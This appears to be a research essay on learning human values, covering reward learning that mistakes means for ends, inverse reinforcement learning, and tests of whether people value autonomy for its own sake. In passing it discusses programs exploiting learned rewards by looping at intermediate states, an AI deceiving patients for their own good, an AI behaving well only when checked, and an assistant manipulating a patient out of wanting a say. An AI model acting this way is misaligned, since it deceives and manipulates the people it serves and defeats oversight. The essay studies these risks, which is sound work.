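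Their third theorem applies this result to the three-state world. A program that maximises the learned reward will always get stuck at the means unless the end is worth barely more than the penalty for getting there. If *ε* is 1%, the program gets stuck for any *M* above about 1.01. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a blend of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too.

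The result depends on how people choose and on what the algorithm can learn. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suppose that people judge behaviour by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. An algorithm that can reward actions as well as states will then give 0 to the best action in each state and a negative number to the others. In the three-state world, moving on would score 0 and staying at the means about −1.2, so the program would move on. If the algorithm learns these numbers exactly, the best behaviour stays the same. If it makes small errors, the total score for going round a loop may come out slightly positive, and the program may repeat the loop forever.

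Knox and colleagues point out that the program can take the action with the highest score at each step, without adding the scores up over time. They argue that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT unintentionally did something like this by training the model to get the best score for its next reply instead of for the whole conversation. This shortcut also works in the three-state world even if the learned reward is the value function, because the end has a higher value than the means. But it doesn't help once developers train a system to maximize the total learned reward over a long task.

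### Where the error could be severe

The three-state world is dangerous because the program can't visit the high-reward state often, and it can easily stay in, or return to, a state that has a high value but a reward well below average.

Marklund and colleagues find something similar in Borja Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 experiments with Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Finishing the level ended the game, so the program could reach the real goal only once, but it could stand on the ladder indefinitely. Trained on a learned reward, it stayed on the top rung. In *Private Eye*, the program kept moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also rewarded nearly catching the suspect, a different mistake from conflation.

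They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist an urge, such as the urge to wash their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A program that learned to treat the first short success as an end could keep producing one-minute successes and never cure anyone, especially since cured patients stop coming. The company would presumably notice and fix this, but the program might then treat some other intermediate step as the end.

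These examples make the danger plausible but don't show how common it is. The first and third theorems apply only to the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of *r* and *V*. Nobody measured *β* in the games, where the evidence is that the programs stopped at a stage that people would value only for what comes next.

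### When people make mistakes

So far, Alice has acted sensibly given her beliefs. But people also act out of habit, forget things and misjudge risks, which makes their choices even harder to interpret. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides the explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The reward function describes what the person wants, and the "planner" describes how they turn those wants into actions, including all their biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions.

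"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Suppose Alice picks vegetables. She may want nothing and pick them by reflex, she may be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does at every moment, or she may hate everything she does and plan so badly that she always picks what she wants least.

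Choosing the simplest explanation of Alice's behaviour would not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any explanation that predicts everything Alice does must contain at least about as much information as a full description of her behaviour. The absurd explanations add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the simplest. A sensible explanation probably needs much more information, because a full account of her errors would have to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

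We can't even tell whether Alice wants to be healthy or ill by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also reverse how the planner uses them, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is about as long. Observers could remove much of the ambiguity for perfectly rational people by watching them in many different environments, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this need not work for people who make mistakes.

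The absurd accounts are simple in any reasonable programming language, but the argument's claim that sensible accounts are much more complex is a conjecture. Even without this conjecture, we would need some reason other than simplicity to reject the reversed account.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that engineers will have to build some of these assumptions into their systems. Economists who study decision rights also rely on such assumptions when they judge whether a participant is paying for control or only following a habit.

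### When the ambiguity matters

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examined which reward functions different kinds of data could never tell apart, even in unlimited amounts. They found that imperfect choices can be more informative than perfect ones. If people make more mistakes when options are close in value, how often they make mistakes shows how much better one option is. Someone who always picked the better option would reveal only how they rank the options.

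Skalse and colleagues also found that the remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Most kinds of data are good enough if a program only has to find the best behaviour in the environment where the learning took place. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a successful application that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Suppose drivers favour a coast road. As long as the roads stay the same, a program can recommend it without knowing whether drivers like the view or want to save time. If a faster tunnel opens, the program needs to know the reason to tell which route they would prefer.

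Skalse and colleagues reached a much bleaker result for changed environments. If the reward can depend on where an action leads, and actions lead to different places than they did during training, many kinds of data put essentially no limit on how wrong the learned reward for those actions could be. Rawat and Rust explain that economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences to predict the effects of a new policy, such as a lower tax on cars in Denmark, where the tax has long been very high.

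Even the reassuring result assumes that the algorithm is right about how people choose. Conflation arises when that assumption is wrong, so it can do harm even in an environment that never changes, as in the three-state world. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) studies a standard model that can explain any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, but acknowledges that the reward that fits need not be the person's own if she doesn't choose as the model assumes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and adds that even seemingly small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can badly distort what an algorithm learns.

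The problem is harder when observers are unsure how an agent thinks the world works as well as what it wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to this case and examines what the agent might do in new conditions. The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more modest aim. It only needs to recover rewards that rank courses of action in the same order as the original rewards, which is enough if the ranking covers everything the system might later do.

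### Two ways to fail the hospital patient

Suppose an assistant has years of records of the hospital patient choosing her own doctors and clinics. She did so only to get good care, because she suspected doctors of steering patients to their friends. If its learned reward treats choosing as an end, the assistant will keep asking her to choose even after she has found a doctor she trusts, and she will have to compare ten physiotherapists when any of them would do. Evidence that her suspicion was unfounded won't change this, because the learned reward reflects how much she wanted to choose, but not why.

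Her case could also have both features that make conflation severe. She will get her new hip only once but can compare hospitals every day. An assistant that maximised the learned reward over time might keep finding another hospital for her to consider and never book the operation, however tedious she found the comparing.

Now suppose that she wants to choose as an end, but engineers have defined the assistant's reward only in terms of results, such as which hospital she goes to and how well her hip heals. The assistant predicts which hospital she would pick and books it. The reward is no lower than if she had chosen the hospital herself, and it is higher if the booking saves her ten minutes. But she has lost the choice, which she wanted to make whatever the result.

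The definition of conflation doesn't cover this second error, which leaves out an end instead of treating a means as an end. More records of her past choices might not correct it, because she made all those choices herself. The records contain no case in which she got the hospital she wanted without choosing it. Introducing an assistant that can choose as well as she can is the kind of change in the environment that makes a learned reward unreliable.

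The second error may also be harder to notice. A patient who is offered too many options can ignore them or complain, and either response is new evidence about what she wants. If her assistant books the right hospital without asking, her medical records look the same as if she had chosen it herself. Engineers can't avoid both errors by giving everyone the same default, because people differ in whether they will pay to make a choice or to avoid making it.

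## How to tell ends from means and installed values from others

To avoid both errors, an assistant would have to find out why this patient wants to choose her hospital. Researchers have several tests for whether a person wants something as an end or as a means, and a different set for where the want came from. All of these tests can give wrong answers, in different ways.

### Imagining a thing on its own

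Moore suggested in *Principia Ethica* testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing in complete isolation. He pictured two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it plainly better for the beautiful one to exist. Moore was asking what is good, but the method can be adapted to find out what people want for its own sake. A patient choosing her hospital, for example, would imagine that her choice had none of its usual effects and ask herself whether she still wanted to make it.

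It is hard to imagine something without its effects. Someone who pictures Moore's beautiful world tends to picture herself looking at it. Isolating some things also changes them. If nothing depended on which hospital the patient chose, her choice would be as trivial as those of Raz's man in the pit. She might care about choosing for its own sake, but only when the choice is important, and the test would then wrongly classify her want as a means.

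Robert Nozick used a similar test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life. If he was right, they want more than pleasant experiences, such as to actually write the novel.

But people might also refuse because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had always lived in such a machine, and to choose between staying and returning to their real lives. When he gave no details about real life, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% did, and when he told them they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard concluded that attachment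 to the status quo explains much of the usual reluctance to plug in. These results are consistent with some people wanting contact with reality as an end, because someone can want that and still want something else more, such as staying out of prison. When students knew nothing about their real lives, about half still chose to return to them.

In the hospital case, the question should therefore be asked in both directions. If patients who usually choose for themselves refuse to give up the choice, and patients whose doctors usually choose refuse to take it over, both groups may simply prefer what they are used to.

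A thought experiment like Nozick's machine could also separate choosing from the feeling of having chosen, which the decision-right experiments could not do. Suppose the doctor offers to book the hospital and then give the patient a perfectly convincing false memory of having picked it herself. If she refuses, the feeling isn't all she wants. But she may only be objecting to the deception, so we would also need to know whether she would mind a false memory about something she doesn't care about choosing, such as the colour of her hospital gown.

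### Taking the benefits away

Researchers can also remove the benefits of a thing in real life and see whether people still want it, as economists do when they offer people a choice between two lotteries they like equally. For the woman who fasts, the test would be whether she still wants to fast after losing her belief that fasting earns a reward.

If the want disappears, the thing wanted was probably a means. The exceptions are ends that people have only under certain conditions. A man may love cooking for its own sake, but only while he has someone to cook for. He would stop if his family moved out, though he never cooked to get anything from them.

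If the want remains, the result is harder to interpret. The researcher may have missed a benefit, or the person may not believe that the benefit has gone, or may be acting out of habit. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets elsewhere. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, they pressed it less than other rats did, so they had evidently been pressing it to get the pellets. But Adams (1982) found that rats with much longer training kept pressing at about the usual rate. This doesn't show that they had come to value pressing levers, because they may have been pressing out of habit. Researchers have had trouble producing this effect in people, so we can't assume that everything people have done for years is a habit. But habit remains a possible explanation whenever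 someone keeps doing something that no longer brings a benefit.

### Changing what choices lead to

A less drastic method is to watch the same person in situations where her choices have different consequences. If a shop starts selling ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables, the made-up scores from the earlier example imply that the Alice who likes vegetables will still pick them 88% of the time. The Alice who wants to be healthy will pick them only about 2% of the time, because they now score four points lower than the ice cream. Seeing her choose one meal there would nearly settle which Alice she is, which a thousand of the old meals could not do.

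*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates this with a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, and some of those paths pass through another square, *y*. The agent may want only to reach *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at *y*. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, then *y* has a reward of its own, and we also learn something about how the two rewards compare.

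An experimenter who could freely redesign the maze would need few experiments. She could first make the agent choose between pairs of squares, many pairs at a time, and keep the winners. With 100 squares, seven rounds would find the best one, and a similar process would find the worst. She could then offer the agent a choice between staying on each remaining square and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent. Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who could only build walls. The agent's main goal was worth 10 and five other squares were worth 1 each. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

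Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what a single environment leaves open. They assume that people choose better options more often but not always, as in the formula for Alice. Let *π*(*a*|*s*) be the chance that a person takes action *a* in situation *s*. In the simplest version, any reward function of the following form explains her behaviour perfectly:

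*r*(*s*, *a*) = log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* × (average *v* of the situations that *a* leads to)

Here *v* can be any value function, and *γ* is the discount factor. A world with three states and two actions in each has six rewards to find. Behaviour supplies only three independent numbers, because the probabilities of the two actions in each state must add up to one. That leaves one unknown for each state, which is how much reward the person expects from that state onward.

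Observing the person in a second environment can supply the missing numbers. The person's rewards are the same in both environments, so subtracting one set of equations from the other removes the rewards and leaves equations about *v* alone. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough in where actions lead, or in how heavily the person discounts the future, the rewards have only one solution, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Moving the vegetables to another shelf wouldn't be enough, because eating them would still lead to the same things. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in measuring behaviour can produce large errors in the rewards.

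Later work has made these conditions easier to use. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple way to check whether a given set of environments is enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines when a reward learned from limited data, which can never reveal the true reward exactly, will work nearly as well as the true one in new environments. By contrast, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for many models of behaviour, even a slightly different discount factor can make a reward learned in one environment badly wrong.

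*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which also decides which environments to use. It first observes an expert in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the rewards, it picks the environment where it will learn the most about what is still uncertain. In the paper's tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well. The paper also proves that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, however many environments are available. For environments outside that set, some error may never go away.

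These results assume that the person's ends stay the same while her surroundings change, and that her choices fit the model. Villin and colleagues show that the error grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the model's standard. People also act on information that observers don't have. According to Rawat and Rust, economists often attribute apparent randomness in people's choices to such information. Alice may avoid the new ice cream because a friend told her it tastes of chalk, or because she doesn't believe the label.

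Villin and colleagues also point out that a person's behaviour gives no information about the rewards of situations they never reach. So more of the hospital patient's old records would not show how much she would mind losing the choice.

### Separating goals from forecasts

People with false beliefs pose a special problem because they may pursue an ordinary goal in a strange way. Marklund and Van Roy try to solve it by changing the algorithm instead of the environment. Their algorithm uses people's comparisons between clips of a robot's behaviour to estimate both the reward during each clip and people's forecast of what will follow it. It can separate the two because a place counts towards the reward when the robot passes through it, but towards the forecast when the clip ends there.

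They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them wrongly believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. This person liked clips that ended in any corner, since every corner seemed close to the goal. The two people therefore made very different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

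The method also works if people ignore the future completely, since the algorithm can then set the forecast to zero. It can fail if people judge each move by how far it falls short of the best move but are wrong about which move that is. The simulated people chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, which real people won't. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult.

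Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the forecasts then cancel out. The same method would work for the hospital patient. She could compare two stories that end with the same hospital, surgeon and recovery, one in which she made the choice and one in which her doctor did. If she prefers the first, the reason must be how she got there. But the endings have to match in every way she cares about. If choosing also leaves her prouder, or more practised at making decisions, the stories end differently and she may prefer the first for one of those effects.

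### Asking people directly

Asking people what they want as ends would be much easier. Clearer Thinking asked participants to sort 60 possible values into ends, means and things they don't value. Of the 215 participants whose answers the website kept, 77% put their own happiness among the ends. Women were more likely than otherwise similar men to include people's freedom to pursue what they choose, while men were more likely to include being able to get what they themselves want. Both values resemble autonomy, so whether men or women appear to value autonomy more can depend on how a survey words it.

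The percentages don't describe the general public. Participants came partly from the website founder's Facebook page and a group for effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible. About two-thirds of the final sample identified at least partly with that movement. Removing people who misunderstood the concept made the answers more meaningful but the sample less typical, since effective altruists were more likely to pass the quiz. According to the website, people also find it very hard to identify their own ends.

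Interviews may help tell ends from means. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something she cares about beyond having somewhere to eat.

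A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what should matter in the reply. Many began with slogans like "Abortion is murder". The interviewer then asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, when the participant had acted on it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It checked that the answers weren't just means to something else, and summarised them on a "values card" that the participant could edit. One person might use "honesty" to mean noticing the limits of her evidence, and another to mean noticing how a listener could misunderstand her.

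The interviews are based on the idea that people can repeat a slogan without having lived by it, but will struggle to describe what they pay attention to when they act on it. The interviews usually took about 15 minutes, including a stage in which participants judged other people's values. 97% of participants ended up with a card describing a value, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Those who started with slogans were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. The most common card among people who had considered an abortion themselves was "Informed Autonomy".

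In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods are necessary because people can make the same choices for different reasons. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and a ranking of her preferences would be the same in both cases. They propose "thick" models of value, which also record why people want things and how their values fit together, and leave out criteria that are merely means. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

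Interviews can expose social pressure that a person recognises as pressure, but they are much less likely to reveal that a value came from others once she has fully absorbed it. For example, a committed communist who has endured prison for the cause could describe in detail what he pays attention to when he acts on it, and many of his memories would be of choices he found deeply meaningful.

The interviews also leave out some ends. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), Joe Edelman says he looks for values in choices that people found meaningful. The host, Spencer Greenberg, objects that some people want to live a long time for its own sake, which may never show up in a meaningful choice. A liking for cheesecake is also an end, but Edelman counts it as a preference rather than a value. He also thinks ends and means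 lie on a spectrum. For example, having a partner is partly a way to get certain kinds of closeness, but in practice it is almost the only way. Imagining the benefits without the partner may therefore not clearly show whether someone wants a partner as an end or as a means.

### Choice blindness

Even sincere people can be wrong about their reasons. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. Using sleight of hand, the researchers sometimes handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked them why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Many explained their "choice" by pointing to features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

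It also happens with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a survey and then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. When the participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer. In later experiments, people who defended an altered answer sometimes moved towards it and still held the new opinion a week later, so an interview can change the values it is supposed to measure.

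This makes the 89.1% less impressive. GPT-4 wrote the cards, and people who accept the opposite of their own opinion may also accept a fluent description of a value they don't hold. Edelman and colleagues themselves say it becomes hard to tell what users want from what they merely accepted when an AI system suggested it. A useful control would be to give some participants a card from somebody else's interview and count how many say it expresses what they care about.

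Choice blindness experiments give more reason to doubt people's explanations of their choices than the choices themselves. They don't show that people lack stable values, since participants had little at stake, and a patient would be more likely to notice if a clerk booked her into a hospital she had rejected. Whether something is an end depends on why a person wants it, so what people say is least reliable on this question. It should count for more when it agrees with what they do after their options change.

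### Finding out where a want came from

Testing where a value came from requires evidence about the past. Comparing cultures gives some evidence of whether a value is innate, as does Byrnes's rule of thumb, but people's circumstances and shared experiences can make both misleading. Even a perfect comparison of cultures would give little evidence of how one patient came to hold a value, because she may have learned from her mother something that most people around her feel without being taught.

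Researchers can trace when an individual's want began and what happened just before, but memory is a poor guide. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their views on busing children between schools to integrate them racially. Later, a persuasive student working for the researchers changed many participants' minds in a discussion. When the participants tried to recall their original answers, they remembered them as much closer to their new opinions than they had been. Diaries, old letters and relatives' recollections would help. It would help even more to find someone similar who missed the influence by chance, like the Chinese students who entered high school a year before the new textbooks arrived. The patient's younger sister, for example, might have grown up with an aunt and never heard their mother's warnings about doctors. But she would differ from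 the patient in many other ways, so the comparison wouldn't prove much.

To show that a value is installed, researchers must show that other people's actions caused it. A patient who came to distrust doctors after one ignored her symptoms has acquired a value, but she worked it out for herself. If her mother told her about such doctors every week, the value is at least partly installed.

The last test is to tell the person how her want arose and see whether it survives. Like Brandt's test, which exposes a desire to vivid information, this tests whether she would endorse the want, so an innate want could disappear when she learns that it evolved to help her ancestors reproduce. An installed want could survive because she is glad somebody taught it to her, or because her upbringing left her unable to question it.

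The way a patient hears the story also matters. She may give up her wish for a say because her doctor sounds authoritative, or cling to it because she resents the doctor's tone. One check would be to ask a comparable group of patients to imagine a different but equally embarrassing origin for their wish. If the imagined story weakens the wish just as much, the embarrassment is probably responsible, rather than the true history. Either way, it makes sense to ask again after a few weeks.

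### Why neither kind of test can replace the other

Tests of whether a want is an end or a means change what the want leads to now, so they cannot show how the person acquired it. If the woman whom a psychologist secretly conditioned to love independence now feels and believes the same things as the woman who learned to love it as a child, the two will give the same answers about Nozick's machine, pay the same amount to keep a choice, and behave the same way in every maze.

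Tests of origin have the opposite limitation. Two sisters may hear the same warnings about doctors from the same mother. One grows up wanting a say in her treatment only to protect herself from bad care, and gives it up when she finds a doctor she trusts. The other wants a say however good the doctor is. A complete record of how the warnings reached them would not show which sister wants a say for its own sake.

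The one weak link between the two questions is that a want that really is innate is unlikely to be only a means.

### Testing the hospital patient

For the patient, it makes sense to start with the simplest explanation and add tests only while her answers leave another explanation possible. The first step is to show her good evidence that her doctor would pick the same hospital she would, and to make sure she believes it. If she still wants to choose, the next step is to ask her again a few days later and attach a small fee to choosing, so that she thinks about it afresh. The third is to find two hospitals she likes equally and offer to toss a coin. Then the doctor can tell her, sincerely, that she is perfectly capable of deciding, and offer once more to do it for her. Questions about her past come last.

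| Test | Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would choose equally well | She lets the doctor choose | She wanted the choice mainly as a means to good care |
| | She still wants to choose | Good care isn't her only reason, unless she doubts the evidence |
| Small fee for choosing | She won't pay | Her wish is weak, or she was following a habit |
| | She pays | Habit is a less likely explanation |
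| Coin toss between equally good hospitals | She accepts the toss | She mainly wanted nobody else to decide for her |
| | She wants to pick | Independence from others isn't all she wants |
| Doctor recognises her competence | She now lets the doctor choose | She mainly wanted respect, or to feel competent |
| | She still wants to choose | Choosing, or running her own affairs, is probably an end for her |
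| Records, and a sister who grew up elsewhere | The wish followed her mother's warnings, and the sister lacks it | It is probably acquired, and partly installed |
| | The wish came before the warnings, or the sister shares it | The warnings were probably not necessary, but it may still be acquired |
| Learning the history | The wish fades and stays away | She doesn't endorse it once she knows its source |
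| | The wish survives for weeks | She probably endorses it, whatever its source |

A real hospital would hardly put a patient through all this before a hip operation, and an assistant could learn a good deal from the first two rows. How much it learns depends on how likely each answer would be if she wanted the choice only as a means. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that we begin by thinking it equally likely that choosing is an end for her or only a means. If it is an end, there is a 90% chance that she will still want to choose after seeing the evidence about her doctor. If it is a means, the chance is 30%, because she may act from habit or not quite believe the evidence. If she still wants to choose, the probability that it is an end rises to:

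(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If she then pays the fee, and people who want the choice as an end are twice as likely to pay as the rest, the probability rises to about 86%. This assumes that the two tests can't go wrong for the same reason. A patient who privately distrusts every doctor would ignore the evidence and also pay the fee, so her payment would be much weaker evidence than we calculated. To rule that out, we would have to find out whether she trusts the doctor, for instance by seeing whether she lets the same doctor make important medical decisions that she has never wanted to make herself, such as which anaesthetic to use.

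## How much the answer should change what an AI is told to respect

Knowing whether the patient values choosing for its own sake or only as a way to get what she wants would help her assistant decide whether to book a hospital without asking. A mistake about whether to ask would do fairly little harm if it affected only one hip operation. Whether people value choosing for its own sake matters much more if an AI could make most of their decisions better than they can.

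### An AI that knows and cares enough

People have two obvious reasons to keep decisions in their own hands. Others usually know less about their interests than they do, and usually care less about them too. An AI might one day do better on both counts, which suggests the following argument:

1. People want to decide for themselves only because anyone else would know or care too little about their interests.
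2. This AI knows and cares enough.
3. People lose nothing by giving up a means once they have what it was for.
4. So people lose nothing by letting this AI decide.

The conclusion covers careers, marriages and laws as well as hospitals. But if people want autonomy for its own sake, premise 1 is false, and the AI would take something from them even if every result was better than they would have reached themselves.

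Premise 1 could be false even if autonomy is only a means. Someone who makes her own choices to develop her judgement, as Mill recommended, values choosing as a means, but an AI can't develop her judgement by choosing for her. The lottery experiments also count against the premise, because many people paid a little to choose for themselves when a stranger's ignorance or indifference could hardly have hurt them. Others paid not to choose, so for small decisions premise 1 is probably false of some people and close to true of others, but nobody has run the experiment with large decisions such as marriage.

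Premise 2 assumes there is something definite for the AI to know. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences by choosing. After a choice, people tend to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. Suppose the patient is torn between a quiet hospital near her sister and a larger one with a better gym. She may have no settled preference for an AI to discover. If she picks the quiet one herself, she may grow fonder of it than if the AI had picked it for her. So even someone who only wants to end up pleased with her hospital may have a reason to choose it herself.

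It is also unclear what caring enough would involve. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that an AI that cared only about results would learn to deceive people for their own good. Patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so the AI would exaggerate how well it works. If we stipulate that a caring AI doesn't lie, even when a lie would speed up a patient's recovery, we need a reason other than her recovery, such as her interest in running her life based on true information. That interest is close to autonomy in the broad sense, which the argument was supposed to show she no longer needs.

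### Whether anyone could check

Even if such an AI existed, people would need to know that they had one. They could test its knowledge by checking how well it predicts their choices. Testing whether it cares is harder, because an AI that cares about the patient and one that behaves well only when somebody is checking would behave the same during the test.

The obvious ways to check an AI's advice are also unreliable. Kazeev and Phan note that people who rate answers outside their own expertise go by fluency, confidence and length, so training on their ratings rewards an AI for seeming competent. They would rather judge an AI by results specified in advance, such as how well patients recover. Flattery can't improve a recovery rate, but they acknowledge that a helpful lie could score as well as honest advice. The patient's satisfaction isn't a reliable check either because, as Kanwal and Tran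 observe, a system can satisfy people either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want.

Someone who wants autonomy only as a means therefore has good reason to keep it while she is unsure whether the AI cares about her. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that letting the AI choose saves her effort worth 2 points, but she loses 50 points if it turns out not to care about her. She should keep the choice if she thinks the chance of that is more than 4%, because 4% of 50 is 2. If she could reverse the decision in time to limit the loss to 5 points, she could accept a risk of up to 40%. Being able to reverse decisions protects her better than making every one herself.

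Even if premise 1 is true, the argument gives people little reason to hand over irreversible decisions today. Better ways of checking an AI's motives would weaken this case for autonomy, but not the case of someone who wants autonomy for its own sake.

### When origin matters

For one decision by one person, it is usually enough to know whether she values choosing for its own sake, regardless of how she came to value it. The origin matters more when engineers have to guess what other people value, or what the same person will value later.

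A company may study users in nine countries and then sell its assistant in fifty. If the wish to choose for oneself is innate, the company has some reason to expect it in the other forty-one. If people acquire it from their culture, the company needs new evidence for each country and each new generation.

Some values may be innate and still vary. Roger Dearnaley, who wrote *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, suggests that people might give group cohesion more weight if their society seemed to be in danger while they were growing up. If this effect were consistent, it might come from an inborn rule that produces different values in different conditions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart for a similar pattern, in which scarcity early in life favours conformity and security while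 stability favours autonomy. A survey in a rich, peaceful country would then be a poor guide to people's values in a country at war, even if people in both were born with the same dispositions. If AI makes the world safer and richer, the next generation might care more about making their own decisions at the same time as machines become better at making decisions for them.

Engineers may also want to predict which values people would keep after thinking them over, and it helps to know whether a value rests on a factual belief. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting the theories changes what they want. The mother's warnings to the patient included claims about doctors that an assistant could check. A basic liking for control doesn't depend on such claims, so new information has less to undermine.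 But many taught values don't rest on mistakes either, so a value's origin is only a rough guide to whether people would keep it.

Third, a value's origin might be used to decide whether an AI may change it. Acquired values are probably easier to change than innate ones, which is a reason to protect them more carefully. If a company rewards its assistant for satisfied users, for example, the assistant may find it easier to talk the patient out of wanting a say than to give her one. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how far she directs it and can stop it, as Ammann proposed, and not on where the old value came from.

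### Three instructions compared

Engineers could give the assistant one of three instructions: get the best results, always leave the choice to the patient, or let her decide how much to delegate. Suppose that comparing hospitals takes her 2 points' worth of effort, and that making the choice is worth 6 points to her if it is an end and nothing if it is only a means. Suppose also that the assistant would choose exactly as well as she would, and that asking her how much she wants to delegate subtracts half a point. The table shows how many points she loses under each instruction compared with the best arrangement for her.

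| Instruction | Choosing is only a means | Choosing is an innate end | Choosing is an acquired end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise results | 0 | 4 | 4, unless the assistant talks her out of the wish |
| Always leave the choice to her | 2 | 0 | 0, but 2 for people who never acquired the wish |
| Let her decide how much to delegate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two columns for ends contain the same numbers because her loss doesn't depend on where the wish came from. The two cases differ only in what could happen to her wish later and in what the instruction does to other people. If the assistant talked her out of the wish, the loss of 4 would disappear from the table, even though she might have objected strongly beforehand.

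Letting her decide how much to delegate is never the best instruction in any column, but its worst loss is the smallest. If *p* is the probability that choosing is an end for her, the expected losses are:

- maximise results: 4*p*
- always leave the choice to her: 2 × (1 − *p*)
- let her decide how much to delegate: 0.5

Letting the patient decide loses least when *p* is between 12.5% and 75%. In the earlier example, *p* reached 75% because she still wanted to choose after seeing good evidence about her doctor. Once she has also paid the fee, the assistant can give her the choice without asking how much she wants to delegate.

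The result depends on how well she knows her own mind. If she misjudges it as often as in that example (30% of the time if choosing is only a means and 10% if it is an end), the third instruction, letting her decide, would lose 1.1 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the average loss is 1 point, the same as for always leaving the choice to her. The third instruction would also be annoying if the assistant asked about every trivial decision, so it would make sense to ask once for each type of decision and let her change her answer.

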